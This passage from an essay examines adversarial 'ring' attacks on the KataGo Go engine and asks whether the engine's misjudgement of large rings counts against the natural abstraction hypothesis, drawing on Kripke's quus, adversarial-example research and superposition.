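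Training on some rings did not fix the rest, which is evidence against a simple bug. Wu argues that ring fights vary in combinatorially many ways. The ring may be large or small and may have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, there may be kos, and the ring may be racing against a group outside it. Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play explores them well, and the network does not apply enough of what it learns from them to rings. On his account, each adversary finds one or two of the remaining flaws more or less at random and stops searching once it wins.

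The positions in these losses are easy for people. An engine with a good concept might still misread a complicated ring, because many capturing races are difficult even for professionals, but that doesn't explain errors in easy positions. Tseng and colleagues propose calling an engine *human-robust* if there is no point in its games at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a substantially better result. None of their defended engines meets this standard. In Scientific American, Wu calls strong Go engines "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

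*Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, reports that finding the new attacks took more computation than attacking an undefended KataGo. Including all earlier training, the adversaries that beat the defended engines at 65,536 visits took between about 3,700 and 7,300 processor-days to train, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary. But an attacker who already has an old adversary needs to run only the last stage of training, which in one case took 293 processor-days.

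Defending against an attack that doesn't change takes even less computing. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues spent 282 processor-days training the engine and 5,114 training the adversaries, about 18 times as much. They think it may be possible to defend a Go engine completely by training it against enough different attacks, and that the main obstacle is the amount of computing needed to find them.

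Their experiment can't rule this out, because it added only about 1.3 per cent to the original network's training. It does show that this amount of practice against one ring attack after another was not enough for the network to handle rings in general. More training might succeed by covering so many kinds of ring that an adversary could no longer find an exception. A better test of whether the network had learned the concept would be to leave one kind of ring out of the training and see whether the engine handles it anyway. The engine's improvement over the first four rounds against an adversary it had never met is a small result of this sort, but it stopped well before the engine was safe from new attacks.

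### The newest networks

According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, contributors were still training KataGo through 2025 to fix particular misjudgements, so one privately trained network posted that April may fall behind the official ones. The page does not specify whether those fixes include rings. It also describes neural networks for Go as already relatively weak in situations with very large groups or capturing races, and small networks as likely to be worse because they have too few layers to take in the whole board.

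The October 2025 release notes for KataGo 1.16.4 describe an experimental feature for analysing games. If the user steps forward through a variation and KataGo finds a good move it had missed, it can use that discovery when the user steps back. The feature is off by default and applies to blind spots of any kind. It could help someone who already suspects that a ring is in danger, but it doesn't change what the network has learned.

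A bigger change came in 2026, when KataGo adopted transformers. According to its update log, the first official release to support them came out in July, and the first transformer networks joined the main training run in late August. By September the developers considered the new networks stronger and more efficient than the old ones, and suspected that training problems were still holding them back. The log does not mention rings.

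There appears to be no published independent test of the 2025 or 2026 networks against a retrained ring attack, so it is unknown whether the current networks judge rings correctly. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger network that KataGo released that month, because testing it would have required changes to their software. The transformer they trained is weak evidence about the current networks, because it was trained far less than KataGo's networks and without KataGo's specially chosen starting positions.

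## Does the weakness count against the natural abstraction hypothesis?

In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a Go player who posts as Taran describes having been certain that AlphaGo and its successors would learn liberties and live groups robustly. These are among the most basic of Go's few concepts, and much of Taran's own progress at the game had come from getting better at recognising and using them. KataGo instead learned something similar that worked in training but failed under attack, and Taran counted this as a point against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

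The argument is informal, but it seems to rest on three premises:

1. If anything in Go is a natural abstraction, liberties and live groups are.
2. Capable learners converge on natural abstractions.
3. KataGo is a capable learner, and it did not converge on liberties and live groups.

These premises imply that Go contains no natural abstractions. If it contained any, liberties and live groups would be among them, and KataGo would have learned them. Wentworth could accept this conclusion, because his hypothesis is about the physical world. But then nobody could cite evidence from games for the hypothesis either, such as the many concepts that separately trained Go networks share. Someone who wants to keep that evidence has to reject one of the premises.

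### Are liberties and live groups natural?

Under the rules of Go, a chain is captured when it has no liberties left, so capture depends only on whether the number of liberties is zero. David Wu suspects that KataGo uses a running count, in which totals pass from stone to stone and can go round a ring more than once. Such a count would still show correctly whether a ring has any liberties, because the total stays at zero if there are none and is above zero if there is at least one, however often it goes round. It would differ from the exact count only in how close it shows a ring to be to capture.

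A defender of the hypothesis could therefore say that the natural concept is *having a liberty*, and that the exact number is only a planning tool. But in a simple capturing race, the exact number is all a player needs to know about a chain, and a player who doubles it will often be wrong about who wins. The running count of a ring depends on how long the counting goes on, so it isn't a fact about the position. If either count is natural, the exact one is the better candidate.

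Wu's comments suggest a different way to reject the premise. If ordinary games hardly distinguish the two counts, and the running count is easier for a network that passes information from point to point, then the running count is arguably the natural concept for that kind of learner.

However, a natural abstraction is supposed to depend on the system being modelled rather than on how the learner is built. If the running count is natural only for learners that compute locally, then the learner's design determines which concept it acquires, as critics of the hypothesis maintain. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also misjudges rings, but nobody has checked whether it uses a running count. If it does, two quite different designs have arrived at the same "wrong" concept, which would make that concept look more natural than it does now.

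Naturalness could also depend on which positions occur. If Go were played on a nine-by-nine board whose left edge joined its right edge and whose top joined its bottom, a straight row of nine stones would form a closed loop. Such loops would probably come up often enough for training to penalise the running count, even though the capture rule would be the same. So the rules alone don't determine which count training favours.

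A defender could accept this and say that an engine's environment is the games it trains on. In that environment the two counts almost always agree, so KataGo has converged about as well as its experience allowed. But an opponent can change the environment. If a concept is natural only for the positions that have come up so far, finding it inside a learner does little to help us predict what the learner will do in new ones.

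"Live group" is a better candidate for a natural abstraction than the liberty count. The result of a game depends on which stones survive, so any learner that plays to win has a reason to judge life and death, whatever its method or the source of its training games. But no player can work out exactly which groups are alive on a crowded board. If learners converge on anything here, they converge on judging life well, so the argument depends on how many errors, and what kind, a learner can make and still have the concept.

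### Do capable learners converge?

Wentworth writes in his short summary, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that "a wide range of cognitive architectures converge to approximately the same abstract concepts". This claim is weaker than the second premise. A few engines that learned in similar ways could all miss a concept that a wide range of other learners would find. Rings also matter in so few ordinary games that most people would accept KataGo's concepts as "approximately the same". Read this loosely, the hypothesis is compatible with the attack, but also with almost any other result.

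Two commenters on Taran's essay argued about a stricter reading of the hypothesis, the attractor reading, on which learners should not settle on a near copy of a natural concept. One wrote that "natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard", and called this a problem of capabilities. On this view, KataGo isn't good enough yet. The other replied that a concept isn't natural in any real sense if it is no easier to find than a corrupted version of it. KataGo settled on a near copy of liberties, and far weaker players could turn the difference into wins, which the second commenter called "a pretty big strike" against the hypothesis.

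The first commenter agreed that it weakened the claim of convergence, and was unsure about the original comment. That left the more modest position that a system does have natural divisions, but a learner finds them only if its designer deliberately optimises for that. This gives up a lot, because much of the hypothesis's appeal is that learners should converge without a designer arranging it.

The reply is persuasive about liberties, but a concept can be hard to find and still be easier to find than its corruptions. For example, no near copy of the binary rule for Nim is both useful and easier to learn. With liberties, learning goes smoothly until it stops at a near copy, because training offers very little reward for going further. It is harder to blame the learner for this than for a failure at Nim, because with liberties it did what its training rewarded.

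How easy a concept is to find also depends on the learner's tools. An ordinary program can avoid double counting by keeping a list of the points it has visited, but this is much harder for a network. The exact count may therefore be the easier concept only for a learner with a suitable memory. Defenders of the hypothesis could answer that all sufficiently capable learners will have such a memory, but they would then have to explain why KataGo isn't capable enough.

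KataGo is more capable than any human player, judging by its results. Adam Gleave, a member of the team that found the attack, told Scientific American that the team had started to call such engines "typically superhuman". KataGo's abilities are also extremely narrow, but on Wentworth's view that would explain only why it lacks a concept, not why it has a concept that nearly matches the human one.

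The critic still has to show that learners stay at the near copy rather than move past it with more training. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacking team's project page, reports that variants of the ring attack beat all three defences the team tried. This is evidence that learners stay there, but only over the amount of extra training those engines received.

### Does KataGo have the concepts or not?

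A commenter, Marcello, read the essay as saying that KataGo had learned "a flawed approximation to the natural abstraction" that groups with two eyes are alive. Taran called this a good summary. (Marcello thought that the engine mistakes the small group inside the ring for dead, but the evidence suggests that it misjudges the ring itself.) But if the approximation is good enough, it is unclear why we should say that KataGo lacks the concept.

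Philosophers have a well-known example of two concepts that agree in every case anyone has tried. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke defined a function he called *quus*:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks how they know that by "plus" they always meant addition and not quus, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum they have done fits both. Remembering a rule such as "count the two heaps together" doesn't help, because the sceptic can ask the same question about the word "count".

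An observer who had seen only KataGo's ordinary games would be in a similar position. Those games fit the hypothesis that KataGo judges whether groups are alive, but they fit almost as well the hypothesis that it judges whether groups are alive or form a large ring. The adversary creates positions that distinguish the two hypotheses, and in them KataGo treats a large ring as alive when it isn't, which is equivalent to answering 5 in Kripke's example. KataGo's case is less puzzling than Kripke's because we can find out what KataGo does with rings.

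Kripke's discussion also gives a reason to hesitate. When someone systematically forgets to carry in addition, we usually say they are making a mistake rather than correctly computing a different function, partly because they would accept the correction. For KataGo, the standard comes from the rules, which determined who won each training game. By that standard, KataGo is mistaken when it judges a doomed ring to be alive. But as far as anyone knows, the network can't check its judgement against a definition and withdraw it. If we ignore its training, we could equally well say that it is applying a different concept correctly.

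The hypothesis is about whether different learners arrive at the same concepts, so we can assess it without deciding whether KataGo's weakness is a mistake or a different concept. Either way, KataGo and an amateur judge rings differently.

If Wu is right, KataGo's running count differs from quus in a more important way. The philosopher David Lewis answered Kripke's sceptic by arguing that addition is a more natural function than quus, and therefore a better interpretation of what people mean. Few would disagree, since quus is addition with an arbitrary exception attached. The running count, on Wu's account, is a short procedure with some corrections for small loops. It goes wrong on large rings, but a description of it wouldn't need to mention them. A near copy like this is harder to dismiss as unnatural, so it is a more serious problem for the attractor reading than a function like quus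 would be.

So far "KataGo" has mostly meant the network, but the full engine also uses search. The search program applies the capture rule exactly, since it has to remove captured stones to keep track of the board. With unlimited time, it would read every ring fight to the end and judge it correctly. One could therefore say that the whole engine has the concept and only lacks the time to apply it.

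That defence has two weaknesses. A programmer wrote the capture rule into the program, so the engine never had to learn it. The search would also need far more time than anyone can provide, since KataGo still chose losing moves in some ring positions after a billion visits. A person worried about a ring can trace it and count its liberties, which takes about twice as long if the ring is twice as big. But a search has to play the fight out move by move, with alternatives at every step, so the work can grow far faster than the ring.

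Optical illusions show why the ability to check matters. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even after one has measured them. We still credit people with the concept of length because they can use a ruler and believe the result. KataGo's nearest equivalent to using a ruler is playing the game out. Training changes only the network, so a claim about what training converges on has to be about the network. The search bears on the separate question of how well the engine can make up for what the network has not learned.

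### The exploit as an abstraction

One commenter on the essay had the opposite intuition from Taran's, seeing adversarial play as another round of abstraction, applied to the much smaller space of KataGo's errors. Taran found the idea hard to follow, but suggested a version of it in which the exploit may be evidence of a natural abstraction that both programs more or less found, because one can describe the exploit in terms of live groups and capturing races. In the alternative Taran described, the adversary would make moves that seemed reasonable but not optimal, KataGo would respond poorly, and the adversary would eventually win without anyone being able to identify a coherent strategy.

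This view has a good deal in its favour. An attack can take more than two hundred moves, but *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* describes the method as simple enough to teach. Taran argued that a chess player preparing to face Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-rated player, could not memorise a dense tree of winning lines, so useful advice from a computer would have to be compressed enough to apply to many positions. The ring attack is advice of this kind, which Taran said people would call a tactic or an insight if it came from a human trainer.

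The weakness also roughly fits the definition of a natural latent, if the parts are KataGo's losses in separate games and the latent is the fact that KataGo rates doomed rings as safe. Redundancy requires that one game be enough to work out the latent. One game might not be enough, but a small batch of game records was enough for Kellin Pelrine. Mediation roughly holds too, because someone who knows about the rings learns little from one loss about how the next will go, apart from details such as which shapes the adversary prefers.

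Different learners have also arrived at the ring attack, including the original adversary, the later "atari" adversary (which did not start out attacking rings), and people who learned it from game records.

KataGo's errors fall into a class that people can describe in words they already had, and changing the colour of one or two stones can move a position out of that class. We would expect this if the concept KataGo uses to judge groups follows the human one closely nearly everywhere else. If KataGo used some alien standard that happened to win games, its errors should look patternless to a human player.

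But a describable error mainly shows that the people describing it share a vocabulary. An eye doctor can say exactly which reds and greens a colour-blind patient confuses, but this doesn't mean that the patient can tell red from green. People can also predict the errors of image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer was most likely to assign to images altered to fool it. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance. Their ability to anticipate the computer's mistakes didn't show that it processed the images as they did.

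It is also doubtful that the adversary has the concepts people use to describe its play. It loses by a wide margin to a novice, and it could have learned which moves tend to work against KataGo without representing eyes, life or races in anything like human terms. Taran's suggestion that both programs found the abstraction therefore needs evidence from inside the adversary's network, and nobody appears to have looked for it.

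Selection is a further problem, because people are more likely to notice, teach and write about an exploit they can explain. The adversary's early method, which the team's Go expert could not describe, is close to Taran's imagined alternative. Even the "stalling" adversary's ring attack begins with passes that its creators can't explain. Search protects KataGo from many of its less tidy weaknesses, which leaves rings as the famous case.

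A short description isn't enough to make something an abstraction about the game, either. Taran jokingly imagines a computer discovering that if White opened with two particular bad moves, Carlsen would have a stroke and start playing at random. This would be very easy to describe and use, but it would hardly count as beating Carlsen. The ring attack is a better candidate because it works from many openings and depends on a real feature of the position, but it summarises how engines respond to rings. A Go player who never played an engine would have no reason to learn it, since other people defend their rings.

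People can describe the pattern in KataGo's weakness, which is decent evidence that its concept is close to the human one and makes it less likely that the weakness is a collection of unrelated errors. But the pattern can't show that the two concepts are the same, so the objection to the attractor reading remains.

### What people owe to teaching

Most human players were taught about liberties and live groups, whereas the argument treats them as learners who converged on these concepts. A beginner hears the capture rule in the first lesson, usually in terms of liberties, and soon after, a teacher or book explains why two eyes make a group safe. Taran improved by learning to recognise and use concepts that Go players had already named. The game also spread from China, so there aren't several independent human traditions to compare. Agreement among players about liberties is therefore poor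 evidence of convergence.

KataGo's network, by contrast, has to learn these concepts from positions, the search's choices and the results of games, apart from what its input maps provide. We don't know how well people would do under the same conditions. They would probably notice fairly soon that groups with two eyes survive, but they would start with many skills that a new network lacks.

Counting is the most important of these. A small child who counts the plates around a table may go past the starting plate and count some twice. Wu attributes the same error to KataGo. Children learn to avoid it by remembering where they began, and they learn this from plates, toys and fingers long before most of them see a Go board. The skill that lets an amateur count the liberties of a ring correctly therefore comes from outside Go.

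This helps the defender of the hypothesis in one respect, because it supports Wentworth's condition that learners need fairly general abilities before we should expect them to converge. It also suggests that any natural abstraction here may be number, with counting liberties as one of its many uses. But it weakens the claim that Go itself leads learners to count liberties exactly, because people already know how to count when they learn the game.

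People also make serious errors. They rely on an impression of which groups are safe and count only when something looks doubtful, so they may not check a group that looks safe until it is too late. Even professionals misread complicated capturing races, and the usual test for a false eye can fail on loops. But a person who becomes suspicious can set the impression aside and count.

A club player who lost a large ring would probably look out for rings in the next game. KataGo's network doesn't change during a match, so the same method can beat it repeatedly. A fairer comparison would be with a person who forgot each game as soon as it ended, though even this person could stop and count.

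Nobody has searched for human blind spots as thoroughly as Wang's team searched for KataGo's. A commenter on Taran's essay imagined querying a simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find a way to beat him. Taran expected such a search to find flaws in Carlsen's play, but thought that only a player nearly as strong as Carlsen could use the pattern, if anyone could understand it at all. That is a plausible guess. People handle rings better than KataGo does, but we don't know whether human concepts would survive an attack designed specifically for them.

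### Features, artefacts or bugs

Researchers had a similar argument about image classifiers several years earlier. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed these errors, which had looked like plain faults, to *non-robust features*. These are patterns in the data that are highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to people.

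In their best-known experiment, they altered images so that a trained network would misclassify them, for example by mistaking a dog for a cat. They labelled each altered image with the network's mistaken answer and trained a new network on only these images. To a person, the labels looked wrong, yet the new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. It must have learned from the alterations, so these contained information that helps distinguish cats from dogs. Buckner points out that this would also explain why the same adversarial example often fools networks with different designs and training data, since they would all have learned the same useful features.

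Some of this fits the ring attack well. In ordinary games, a high running count is a good sign that a chain is safe, but an opponent can make it misleading by building a ring. The error also occurs in several separately trained engines. One could adapt the experiment to Go by training a new network only on doomed rings labelled with KataGo's mistaken evaluations, then testing it on ordinary groups. If it did well, that would show that KataGo's errors contain useful information about life and death.

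The account fits less well in two respects. First, people cannot understand the features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, whereas anyone can see a ring. Second, people decide what counts as an error in classifying images. Ilyas and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between a notion of robustness that humans specify and the geometry of the data, so a classifier that calls an altered dog a cat may be responding to something real that people cannot see. Nobody can defend KataGo's evaluation of a doomed ring in this way, because White captures the ring.

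Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that some adversarial examples are errors of one classifier that don't reflect any useful feature. Go engines make errors like this too, the clearest being the patched KataGo's inability to pass in a seki. The ring error doesn't fit this description well, because so many engines share it.

Buckner considers a further possibility, that the features behind such errors are *artefacts*, patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with what it records, like lens flare in a photograph. The flare isn't part of the scene, but it isn't random, and it shows roughly where the sun was. Buckner worries that if networks make accurate predictions from features people can't interpret, scientists will need to know which features belong to the world and which come from the network, but will usually have no independent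 way to check. The "riddle of induction" in his title is Nelson Goodman's puzzle, which is similar to quus but older. It asks why we expect emeralds to stay green and not to be "grue", which means green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise.

In Go, the rules provide the independent check that scientists often lack. If Wu is right, the inflated liberty count of a ring is clearly an artefact, because nothing on the board corresponds to the extra liberties. Engines that add up liberties in this way would all make the error, which would explain how an error can be widely shared without being an abstraction of the game.

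More recently, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to store them in, so the features overlap and can interfere with one another. Large rings are rare, and a network loses little by letting a rare feature overlap with others. But if the overlaps were largely accidental, we would expect separately trained engines to have trouble with different shapes. Superposition would explain the shared ring error only if something in the data led all the engines to the same overlap.

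The best account depends on how the network makes its mistake. If it counts liberties twice, the error comes from its procedure, and the exact count could still be a natural abstraction that this kind of learner computes badly. But the network might instead have learned that stones forming a closed ring usually survive, which would be a real regularity of ordinary games. The error would then be closer to a non-robust feature, and it would be harder to say that the network had simply computed the human concept badly, because it would be relying on a different fact about the games it had seen.
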